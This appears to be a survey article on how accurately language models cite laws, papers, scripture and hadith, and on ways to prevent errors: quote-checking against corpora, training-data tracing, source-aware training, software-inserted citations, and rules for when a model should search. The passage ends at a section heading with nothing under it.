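*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 Thai court cases, with results as of November 13, 2026. In one setting, a model received only the facts, the questions and the date of the decision, so every section of law it cited came from memory. The researchers looked up each section in a collection of 5,912 Thai laws. They counted it as invented if the law didn't exist or had no section with that number, and left out citations they couldn't confirm or rule out using the collection. Three AI judges also graded each answer from 0 to 10 by the rules of the Thai bar examination.

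In a second setting, the models could search the law in force on the date of the decision. Here are the results for some of the best and worst models:

| Model | Invented sections, from memory | Score from memory | Score with search | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 | 7.19 | 7.55 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.6 |
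| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 3.08 | 4.80 | 10.3 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 1.23 | 1.45 | 2.9 |

With the search tool, 27 models improved by 0.21 to 2.60 points and six got slightly worse. Four of those six never used the tool, and a fifth used it in about a third of cases. The sixth searched 2.8 times per case but apparently couldn't use what it found. The commercial models invented almost no sections when they could search. Four small models adapted for Thai still invented between 2.0% and 23.8% of the sections they cited, because they rarely or never searched.

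The near-zero rates from memory are weaker evidence of good memory than they seem. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code has more than 1,500 sections. A model that named the code and picked a number below 1,500 at random would nearly always hit a real section. Consistent with this, 82% of all the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and only 18% cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

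References to US court decisions are harder to guess, because each combines a case name with a volume and a page. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. One possible reason for the increase is that the newer models cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, although the study didn't test this.

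### A real section number with the wrong words

Even a model that invents no sections may cite the wrong ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used the F1 score to compare the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on. If the court relied on four sections and a model cites eight, including three of the court's, the model's precision is 3/8, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 is 2 × 0.375 × 0.75 / (0.375 + 0.75) = 0.5. No model had an F1 above 0.60 when citing from memory. Citing a section the court didn't mention lowers the score, even though that section may still bear on the case.

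The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can quote a section exactly, and a section number alone doesn't identify the right wording, because the wording can change. The 1941 text of Section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act protected certain buyers from the two preceding sections, but the 1999 text protects them from only one. A court applied the 1941 text in 1996, so a model that recited the current section perfectly would be quoting the wrong law for that case. This problem is common, since about half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite law that has since changed.

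They measured the effect by giving 13 open models the right sections in either the old or the current version. The current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points when an amendment had changed the rule that decided the case, but it didn't change the score when the amendment had changed only the wording. This is reasonable for grading legal reasoning, but it also means that a model could probably misquote a section without losing points if it kept the rule intact.

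### References that are half right

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with no search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 described papers that don't exist.

Models memorize often-copied text more readily. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the copies in GPT-4.1's training data, so Niimi used each paper's citation count as a substitute. Niimi calculated how similar each reference to a real paper was to the correct record. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75.

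Niimi then fitted an S-shaped curve to the similarity scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

similarity = 1 / (1 + exp(2.360 − 0.523 · ln c)),

where c is the number of citations. The curve reaches its midpoint when ln c = 2.360/0.523 ≈ 4.51, which is about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where the model starts to change from making up references to remembering them.

The paper also gives a second threshold, 1,248 citations, above which it describes references as nearly verbatim. This number doesn't come from the curve. It is the lowest citation count among the references that were almost perfect, and the curve itself reaches only about 0.80 there. Some references to much more famous papers were wrong, including this one, to a paper with 12,218 citations:

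| Field | GPT-4.1's version | Correct record |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks | The same |
| First author | Lewis | Lewis |
| Year | 2023 | 2020 |
| Published in | Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems |
| Volume | 11 | 33 |
| Pages | 945–963 | 9459–9474 |

So 1,248 citations is roughly where exact recall becomes possible for this model, not where it becomes dependable.

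The errors in this reference are typical. Among the 68 half-right references, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Journal names and full author lists began to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in many kinds of writing, but give its page numbers only in reference lists. A model may therefore have seen the title far more often than the page numbers.

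The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates a plausible year from the topic. But the model may simply have copied the year from the template it was given to fill in, which was 2023, or tried to satisfy the request for recent papers. It gave the year as 2023 in all four of the wrong references that the paper prints next to the correct records.

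A wrong year can lead to other errors. The model placed *Switch Transformers* in volume 36 of *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*, but the paper appeared in a different journal in 2022. Volume 33 is from 2020 and volume 34 from 2021, so volume 36 is from 2023. The model seems to have reconstructed the volume number by counting forward, as it could for Hart's article, but from the wrong starting point. The prompt told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but it filled in these fields anyway.

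### How often models invent a paper

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The researchers searched bibliographic databases and the web for each title and counted a reference as invalid if no title they found was at least 90% similar. Of the 331,809 references they could read, 50.29% were invalid by this test. They checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

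The models date from December 2024 to September 2025, so all are now old. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, at 14%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest, at 95%. Claude Sonnet 4 had 22%, GPT-5 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%. Each prompt required 10, 20 or 30 references, which pushes a model to invent some once it runs out of papers it remembers. Xu and colleagues describe the rates as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

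The prompt also affected what the models invented. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, and it had assembled most of the titles from example papers in the prompt.

Xu and colleagues matched only titles, so their test would have passed GPT-4.1's reference to the retrieval paper, even though the year, journal, volume and pages were wrong. The share of exact references must therefore be lower than the 49.71% that counted as valid, and Niimi's results suggest it could be much lower.

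Two of their other findings fit the idea that models remember what appeared often in training. The share of invalid references rose from 28% for papers dated 2000 to 99% for papers dated 2025, which had little or no time to enter the training data. When the researchers repeated a prompt, valid references also recurred more consistently than invalid ones. The papers that recurred most were famous, including the retrieval paper. Repetition across runs is therefore some evidence that a paper exists, but not that the page numbers are correct.

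### Bible verses

Bobby Gruenewald, founder and chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion, gave the most widely quoted figures for scripture. Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder* reports his claim that the best model misquotes the most popular versions of the Bible at least 15% of the time, and some models up to 60%. Australian Prayer Network's *AI’s Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%* (2026) carried the same claim in March.

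The interview gives no details of the method, including the models, the verses and the number of verses tested. Gruenewald counts changed commas as errors, which is fair for scripture but could account for a large part of the 15%. Without the method, we can't tell whether the figure applies to famous verses or obscure ones, or whether it still holds for newer models.

*results with responses* tests models from around 2024 by comparing their output word for word with the King James Version. For a verse about the Levites leaving their land, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were exact. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed "possession" to "possessions" and "cast them off" to "cast them out". Another model got the first half of the verse exactly right, so a reader who recognized it would have had good reason to trust the rest. But the model ended with "for their bread was not found", which isn't in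 the verse.

### The Qur'an and hadith

Tests on Islamic texts deserve more weight than Gruenewald's figures because the researchers describe their methods. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on four-option questions in Arabic between December 2025 and March 2026. Over half of the Qur'an questions give a chapter and verse number and ask for the text. The wrong options include the most similarly worded verse in the Qur'an and a verse two places away. Another option, sometimes the correct one, is that no such verse exists. Overall accuracy on the Qur'an questions ranged from 32.4% to 99.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

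Picking a verse from four options is much easier than writing it out. The researchers also removed the Arabic vowel marks, so the test ignores some differences that would matter in an exact quotation. A model that scores 99% can match verse numbers to verses very well, but it could still misquote the verses.

One set of 1,000 questions comes closer to testing exact wording. Each question asks the model to fill in a word missing from a hadith, a report of what Muhammad said or did. The wrong options are synonyms of the right one, so someone who remembered only the gist couldn't choose between them. But the published hadith score combines these questions with 3,000 others on matters such as which collection a hadith comes from.

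### How Ansari handles canonical texts

Ansari is an Islamic assistant whose developers decided not to rely on the model's memory for scripture (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026, *Ansari*). When a user asks a question, a commercial model (currently Gemini 3.5 Flash) can search the Qur'an, collections of hadith, a roughly 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law, and an encyclopedia of commentary on the Qur'an. It can make up to ten searches before it has to answer.

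The search tools return each verse in Arabic and in translation, with its number, and each hadith with its collection, number and grade of authenticity. Under its instructions, the model may cite the Qur'an and hadith only from these results, and may attribute a statement to a scholar only with specific evidence.

This deals directly with invented verses but less completely with misquoted ones, because the model still writes out the quotation one token at a time, with the source in its prompt. Copying from a prompt is far easier than recalling from the weights, but Kadous and colleagues don't describe any step that checks the finished quotation against the retrieved text. They also don't describe software that inserts the passage directly, which would remove the risk of a copying error.

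The evidence that Ansari avoids fabrication is encouraging but limited. Human raters found no hallucinations in its answers to 34 questions during Ramadan. If the true rate were 8%, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 34 answers, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. On a separate benchmark of Islamic legal reasoning, an earlier configuration of Ansari had a hallucination rate of 21.4%, almost the same as GPT-5's 21.3%. Retrieving the text of a ruling doesn't ensure that the model draws the right conclusion from it.

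An outside comparison also found little advantage. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025), an AI grader with search tools scored essays on 50 topics. For citations, GPT-4o got 3.38 out of 5 and an earlier version of Ansari got 3.32. The score covers both whether the sources are accurate and how well the essay uses them, so it doesn't isolate exact wording either.

### Why famous texts still come out wrong

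The results suggest that frequent repetition makes exact recall more likely. But people also repeat mistakes, so a model can recall a reference exactly and still give wrong information. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for the *AugMix* paper in 16 published papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to it.

Repetition also helps less when several similar versions exist. GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020, and other researchers wrote surveys with similar titles. The invented reference combines Goodfellow's author list, the 2014 wording, the 2020 journal and a subtitle that suits a survey. The 2020 paper alone had 19,612 citations, so a lack of exposure doesn't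 explain the error. Niimi compares the effect, only as an analogy, to a kind of neural network in which similar memories merge into a false one.

The same thing could happen with translations. Suppose three equally common translations of a verse read as follows:

| Translation | Text |
|---|---|
| A | He will come to the town at dusk |
| B | He will come to the city at evening |
| C | He shall come to the city at dusk |

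If a model chooses the most common word at each point, without keeping track of which translation it is following, it will write "He will come to the city at dusk". Each word appears in at least two of the three translations, but the whole sentence appears in none of them. A model that keeps track will avoid this blend, and asking for a particular translation should help it do so.

Direct evidence of blended translations is weak. Best of AI's *Can LLMs accurately recall the Bible*, a summary of someone else's test, reports that smaller models frequently mix up translations or paraphrase, while larger ones recall verses more accurately. Researchers could test whether blending causes misquotation by asking models for the same verses of the Qur'an in Arabic and in a named English translation. The Arabic text is standard, while English translations differ in wording, so if blending is the cause,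 the English quotations should contain more errors, and many of the wrong words should come from other translations.

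## Producing exact text: checkable quotation and pointers filled by software

A model that writes out a verse or a reference token by token can get a word wrong with no visible sign of the error. Ordinary software can catch such errors by comparing the text with a trusted source, or prevent them by inserting the source text. Neither method requires the model to know how well it remembers the passage.

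*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone et al., 2024) was the first to show that preference training can make models quote much more from memory. Its method, Quote-Tuning, rewards a model for writing strings that also occur in Wikipedia. Software then highlights those strings, so the reader only has to check the rest.

### A fast test for copied text

Quote-Tuning compares hundreds of thousands of responses with all of Wikipedia, so the test has to be quick. It uses a tool from *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) that relies on a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each string in the corpus, the software calculates a few positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To test a new string, it calculates that string's positions and checks whether those bits are all 1.

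Suppose one string sets bits 3 and 8, and another sets bits 5 and 9. A string with positions 3 and 4 can't be in the filter, because bit 4 is still 0. But a string with positions 3 and 9 passes the test even if it was never added. The filter can therefore give false positives but never misses a string it contains. Marone and Van Durme built a filter for the Pile that takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the corpus, and wrongly accepts about one string in a thousand. To save space, it contains only back-to-back strings of 50 characters, so a copied passage must be at least 99 characters long to guarantee that it includes a whole one.

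Zhang and colleagues measure quoting with a score from *According to* (2023), a paper on prompts that make models quote more. The score slides a window of 25 characters along the response and counts the matches:

score = windows found in the corpus / all windows in the response.

A 224-character answer has 200 windows. One copied run of 124 characters accounts for 100 of them and gives a score of 50%. Five unrelated 44-character runs, separated by single characters, give the same score, although the single long quotation is much more useful to a reader. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the score.

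### Training a model to quote

For each of 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google, the researchers sampled 32 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023. They looked for pairs of answers whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths differed by less than 10%. Without the length rule, the trained model wrote shorter answers. If several pairs qualified, the researchers kept the one with the highest average score.

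They then trained the model to prefer the answer with more quotation, using direct preference optimization. For each pair, this method minimizes

−log σ(β · [log(p₁/r₁) − log(p₂/r₂)]),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred answer and the other one, r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities before training, and σ is the logistic function. With β = 0.05, the value used here, the loss starts at 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.659.

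The table shows the average quoting score on three tasks. The model tested on Reddit questions was trained on Google questions. For the Wikipedia task, the researchers separately trained the base version of Llama 2 to continue passages.

| Task | Before | Best of 32 samples | After Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 34.9% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Reddit questions | 26.8% | 37.6% | 41.4% |
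| Continuing Wikipedia passages | 25.7% | 47.9% | 59.2% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of 130%, comes from the last row. Just telling the model to use information from Wikipedia raised the score by little more than a point on either set of questions. The middle column shows that the untrained model could already quote a lot in the best of 32 attempts, so much of the training's effect was to make it quote routinely rather than occasionally.

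The answers stayed about as similar to reference answers as before, and scores on four general benchmarks fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The model also became more cautious. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, for example, it replied that it had no information, which counts as true but uninformative. Caution alone doesn't explain the gain, because such replies don't count toward that share.

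Quote-Tuning changes what a model writes, but doesn't teach it to report which words it is quoting. Software highlights those words afterwards, along with much that nobody would call a quotation. The phrase "one of the greatest basketball players" has 38 characters, long enough to be highlighted if it appears anywhere in Wikipedia. In a large sample of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 79% of 10-character strings occurred elsewhere in the sample, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character ones. Requiring longer matches would therefore give fewer but more meaningful ones.

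### Searching all of a model's training data

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that, unlike a Bloom filter, can show where a matching string came from. It indexes five trillion tokens of public training text using a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text from that position to the end. For the string "aabaca", the sorted pieces are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca", so the suffix array is their starting positions, 6, 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. The first four entries are all the places where "a" occurs. The occurrences of any phrase are next to each other in the same way, so software can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list being searched. A trillion tokens take about 40 halvings, and the engine counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

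Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this engine to compare the answers of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with everything the models had trained on. For the largest model, that was 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing sentence boundaries.
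2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

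This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. A model that graded the results rated the top document relevant in 63% of cases. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

An example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, shows why an answer made of matching text can still be false. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, one matching stretch ends after her date of birth with the word "in", the next starts with her birthplace, and a later one breaks off partway through the title of her Eurovision song. Each stretch may come from a different page, so a biography pieced together this way could be highlighted as matching almost from end to end even if it combined one singer's birthplace with another's prize.

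The search also misses text copied with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after someone renames the variables in a piece of code, OLMoTrace finds only short fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

### Teaching a model to name the document

Researchers have trained models to name a source from parametric memory instead of searching for one afterwards. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* used 100,000 synthetic documents with facts about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for one about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on the documents and then on questions whose answers ended with an identifier.

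When the identifier came after every sentence in training, the model ranked the right identifier first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, on documents it had never practiced citing. With random numbers as identifiers, the figure was 39.8%. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document worked poorly, probably because the model had learned to produce it after the full text rather than after a single fact. This placement worked much better if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

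In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang and colleagues moved to real documents, using titles as identifiers. Their simpler method, *passive indexing*, adds the title to the end of each piece of text. *Active indexing* also trains the model on generated questions that name a document and ask about its contents, and on generated answers that combine several documents and cite each one. The added text was seven times the size of the original documents. The table shows the share of Qwen2.5 7B's citations that were correct.

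| Source of the facts | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

GPT-4.1 scored 93% for accuracy on the questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations matched. Its citation score of zero on web pages means little, because a model had generated titles for pages that lacked good ones, and GPT-4.1 could not have learned them.

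A separate experiment on the invented documents shows that exact memory helps little with citing facts. After many repetitions of passive indexing, the model named the right title for 75% of documents when it saw the full text, but for only 6% of its own answers to questions. With active indexing, the figures were 95% and 54%. The model still cited correctly 40% of the time when many other titles were closer in meaning to the answer, so it wasn't just guessing titles that sounded right.

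In both studies, software limited the model to identifiers that exist, so every citation would pass a check for nonexistent sources. Yet more than half of the citations in the main tests of both studies were wrong. Even a correct title doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document, unless the document is invented and no other document states the fact.

### Software that inserts the text

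A model that can name a document doesn't have to write out its contents. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that gives a model access to DBLP, a computer science bibliography with over six million entries. The model searches DBLP, picks a paper, and passes on only its record key and a label for the citation. A program then fetches the record and later writes it to a file, so the reference details in that file never pass through the model's output.

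Szeider tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, three times on 104 vague references, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". In a second setup, the model could search DBLP but wrote the entries itself. In a third, it could only search the web.

| Result | Web search only | Model copies from DBLP | Software copies from DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every field correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
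| Right paper, something missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, something wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". It made no such errors when given the DBLP record, even when it copied the record itself. Letting software copy the record had the advantage of preserving every detail, including page numbers and the permanent link to the paper.

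The zeros in the last column are partly a result of how the test was designed. Szeider took the correct answers from DBLP, so an entry that software copies from DBLP has to match whenever the model picks the right paper. The 82.7% therefore measures how often the model picked the right paper. A mistake in DBLP's record would also have counted as correct.

### One reference through both designs

A reference with the right title can still have errors in its other details. For example, GPT-4.1 cited the retrieval paper by Lewis and colleagues with the right title but the wrong journal, volume and pages.

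Suppose a model writes this wrong reference and software checks it against a large corpus in windows of 25 characters. The title matches because the paper exists, and the journal name matches because thousands of other references contain it. The page range has only seven characters, so the software can test it only together with the surrounding text, which may fail to match even when the page range is right because reference lists use different punctuation. Most of the wrong reference would be highlighted as matching, and the test would be least reliable on the page range, where errors are most likely. A tool that displays the matching documents is more helpful, since a reader might find the correct entry in one of them.

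In Szeider's design, the user might write "the Lewis retrieval paper from 2020". The model searches DBLP, chooses a record and passes its key to the program. If the model miscopies the key and no such record exists, the program reports an error and the model can try again. If the model chooses another paper by someone called Lewis, or a preprint instead of the conference version, the program returns an accurate reference for the wrong record. Szeider suggests having the model ask the user when several papers fit.

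| Possible error | Model writes, software checks | Model gives a key, software inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong page number | Yes, and the check may miss it | Only if the database is wrong |
| Invented paper | Yes, but the title probably won't match | No |
| Real paper, but not the intended one | Yes | Yes |
| Paper doesn't support the claim | Yes | Yes |

The same design could work for laws and scripture. A model would give the number of a verse and the name of a translation, and software would insert the words. For a law, the model would also need to give a date. Otherwise, the software might insert the current text in a discussion of a case decided under an older version.

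### What a match can establish

A match shows that a string occurs in a collection of documents, but the string may still be false. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* describes how Ai2 investigated a model with 13 billion weights that wrongly gave August 2023 as the date its knowledge ended. OLMoTrace found the claim in text from the last stage of the model's training, which helped explain the error.

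A matching sentence may also be out of date. If a page from 2020 names a country's prime minister, an answer that repeats the name will still match the page after that person has left office. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains that a model's stated cutoff often differs from the model's actual knowledge of a topic, so the stated cutoff is a poor guide to this risk.

Misattributed quotations are harder to catch, since the wrong name may be on more pages than the right one. Many people credit Albert Einstein with the saying that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results, but nobody is sure who said it first. A search would find both the saying and the attribution. After Quote-Tuning, Llama 2 did add that it is unclear whether Einstein said it, which the original model had not.

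Some matches are too common to mean anything. When Liu and colleagues compared human writing with an index that didn't contain it, the last six tokens at a typical point in the text occurred somewhere in the index. Even 50-character strings can match by coincidence. Marone and Van Durme found one, "National Counterintelligence and Security Center," both in the Pile and in newspaper articles written years later.

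Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured how much ordinary chatbot writing consists of such strings. Between 7% and 15% of the text from 2024 models was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. Most of the human writers who did similar tasks produced no such strings, so the matches aren't all coincidences, and the models seem to reuse stored text. But when the researchers asked for news articles, the overlap was only about twice as high for events before a model's cutoff as for events after it. This suggests that about half of the overlap for the earlier events doesn't depend on the model having read about them.

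A match also doesn't prove that the model stored the string, because the model may have worked out the same words. GeekWire reports that after Anthropic traced how one of its models calculates 36 + 59, Ai2 found "36 + 59 = 95" several times in its own training data. GeekWire suggests that a model may simply have repeated an answer it had seen, but the match is also consistent with calculation, and Anthropic's evidence of calculation comes from a different model.

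A string's absence from the training data also doesn't rule out that the model learned it there, since the data may contain a slightly different version. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that a model retrained without the exact strings it could complete still completed about 40% of them. Some were predictable, and others had near-copies in the remaining data. Removing partial matches as well reduced the figure to about 1%.

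For most commercial models, outsiders can't run any of these tests on the real training data. Aerni and colleagues had to use ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022 instead. That text leaves out newer and private sources, so their figures are probably too low. Llama 2's training data isn't public either, so Zhang and colleagues likewise had to assume that it included Wikipedia, which is very likely.

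Marone and Van Durme point out that a company could publish a Bloom filter of its training data without publishing the text. Anyone could then check whether a long quotation was in the data. But they couldn't tell from the filter whether the author of the source document was quoting someone else, joking or wrong, because they couldn't open the document.

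## When to look a fact up, and whether the source was used

Software can insert an exact passage only after a person or the model has decided to fetch it. Fetching takes time and money, so a model that can search needs a rule for when to search.

Let e be the chance that an answer from memory is wrong, L the cost of the error, and C the cost of a search. If searching always produced the right answer, the model should look something up whenever

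e · L > C.

Suppose a search takes three seconds and an error wastes 30 seconds of the user's time. The search time is realistic, since *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts the delay in one common design at two to five seconds per search. Searching then saves time on average when the chance of error is above 10%. If a user asks roughly when Hart studied the feeling of knowing, and the model is 95% sure that it was in the 1960s, the model should answer from memory, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 seconds, which is less than the time a search would take.

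Now suppose the user wants 50 words of Hart's article, exactly as printed. One wrong word spoils a quotation, so e is the chance that *any* word is wrong. If the model gets each word right with probability 0.995, independently of the others, it gets all 50 right about 78% of the time (0.995^50 ≈ 0.778). The expected time lost to errors is now 0.22 × 30, or nearly seven seconds, so the model should search, even though each word is much more likely to be right than the decade was. With these numbers, searching saves time on average for any quotation of 22 words or more. In a court filing, where a misquotation might waste an hour, it would save time even for a single word.

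### When searching makes the answer worse

The simple rule assumes that a search always succeeds. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, drop this assumption. They argue that a system should search only if

P(finds the right passage) · P(answers correctly from it) > P(answers correctly from memory).

If a search engine finds the right passage 80% of the time and the model reads it correctly 90% of the time, searching gives a right answer 72% of the time. A model that would be right 75% of the time from memory should then not search, even if C is zero. Under the two rules combined, a search is worthwhile if the increase in the chance of being right, multiplied by L, is greater than C. For exact quotations, software can copy the passage, which brings the second probability (90% in this example) close to 1.

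Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, three retrieved passages for every question. Its average score on five sets of questions rose from 31.9% to 38.8%, but its score on one of them, WebQuestions, fell from 25.4% to 22.9%. These scores count only answers that exactly match a reference answer. A more lenient score, based on shared words, rose slightly on WebQuestions, so part of the fall may come from how the model phrased its answers.

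The hard part is estimating the chance that the model's memory is right. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues based the estimate on the popularity of the question's subject, and searched only when the subject was obscure. This works well for subjects the model has stored nothing about. But because Obama is well known, it would let a model answer from memory that he was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu. *Self-RAG* (2024) trained the model itself to request a search by printing special tokens. Guo and colleagues point out that only the company that owns a commercial model can add such tokens, because doing so requires retraining the model.

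Simply asking a model whether it needs to search can fail badly. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen2.5 7B decide, it requested a search for about one question in a thousand. It averaged 22.9%, compared with 35.8% when it searched every time.

Their own system uses the probability of the model's answer instead. The model first answers from memory, and the software calculates

u = −(1/T) · log P(answer),

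where T is the number of tokens in the answer. It searches if u is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 means that the tokens need an average probability of about 99% for the answer to stand. On trivia questions, the 72B model then searched for 54% of the questions and scored 67.2%, compared with 62.5% without searching and 64.3% with a search every time. The system also uses a better search method, which accounts for some of this gain.

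During long reasoning, the need for a fact may become apparent only halfway through. Guo and colleagues therefore check for uncertainty after each step. They combine the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in that step, and whether three alternative continuations agree. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four facts, their system scored 71.2% for word overlap with the right answers and made 1.8 searches per question, compared with 65.4% and 3.4 searches for a system that searched at fixed intervals.

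### MetaRAG: comparing belief with action

Even if a model can judge whether it needs to search, it may not act on that judgment. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to act on it. At each step, the model sees the question and the results of any earlier searches, then either searches again or answers, with at most four turns in total.

Before the model chooses, the software proposes one of the two actions at random, and the model has to reason about whether the proposal is sensible. During training, the software also gives the model the same question and search results in a separate prompt, which asks whether it can answer confidently and allows only "Yes" or "No". The belief score is

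b = P(Yes) − P(No),

with the two probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, b is 0.6. A step is consistent if the model answers when b is positive or searches when b is negative. Searching with a positive b is *over-search*, and answering with a negative b is *under-search*.

The reward for a whole attempt is

R = A · (1 + 0.1 · S),

where A is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the share of consistent steps. Suppose the model searches twice and then answers correctly, but b was already 0.6 before the second search. Two of its three steps were consistent, so it earns about 1.07. Stopping after the first search would have earned 1.10. A wrong answer earns nothing however consistent the steps were, so the model can't gain by reporting confidence and stopping early. When Qi and colleagues removed this safeguard, the smaller of their two main models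 searched less and its accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6%.

The table compares MetaRAG with three other ways of training Qwen2.5 models to search, giving each method's average accuracy on seven sets of questions and its number of searches per question. Search-R1 rewards only right answers, HiPRAG has another model judge the searches, and GiGPO gives separate credit for individual steps.

| Training method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches |
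|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.6% | 2.45 | 39.6% | 2.61 |
| HiPRAG | 36.6% | 1.75 | 42.9% | 2.17 |
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 | 43.9% | 1.25 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 | 45.4% | 1.74 |

Per 100 questions, the 7B MetaRAG model gets 1.5 more answers right than GiGPO but makes 49 more searches. The extra searches are worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong answer is worth more than about 33 searches.

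MetaRAG's belief comparison cuts searches by about a quarter but doesn't improve accuracy. Without it, the 3B model made 2.14 searches per question instead of 1.60, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 41.9%. Checking a proposed action seems to matter more for accuracy, which fell to 40.4% without that step.

Qi and colleagues also found that training barely improved how well the 7B model's uncertainty separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The AUROC was 0.595 before training and 0.602 after. The other three methods lowered it, so keeping it level has some value. But a model that is confidently wrong about Obama's birthplace would answer without searching, and MetaRAG would count that step as consistent.

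The belief score measures whether the model can answer from everything available, including the search results, so it also can't show whether an answer came from memory or from those results. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) similarly rose when they added a Wikipedia article to the prompt.

### A case where documents disrupted reasoning

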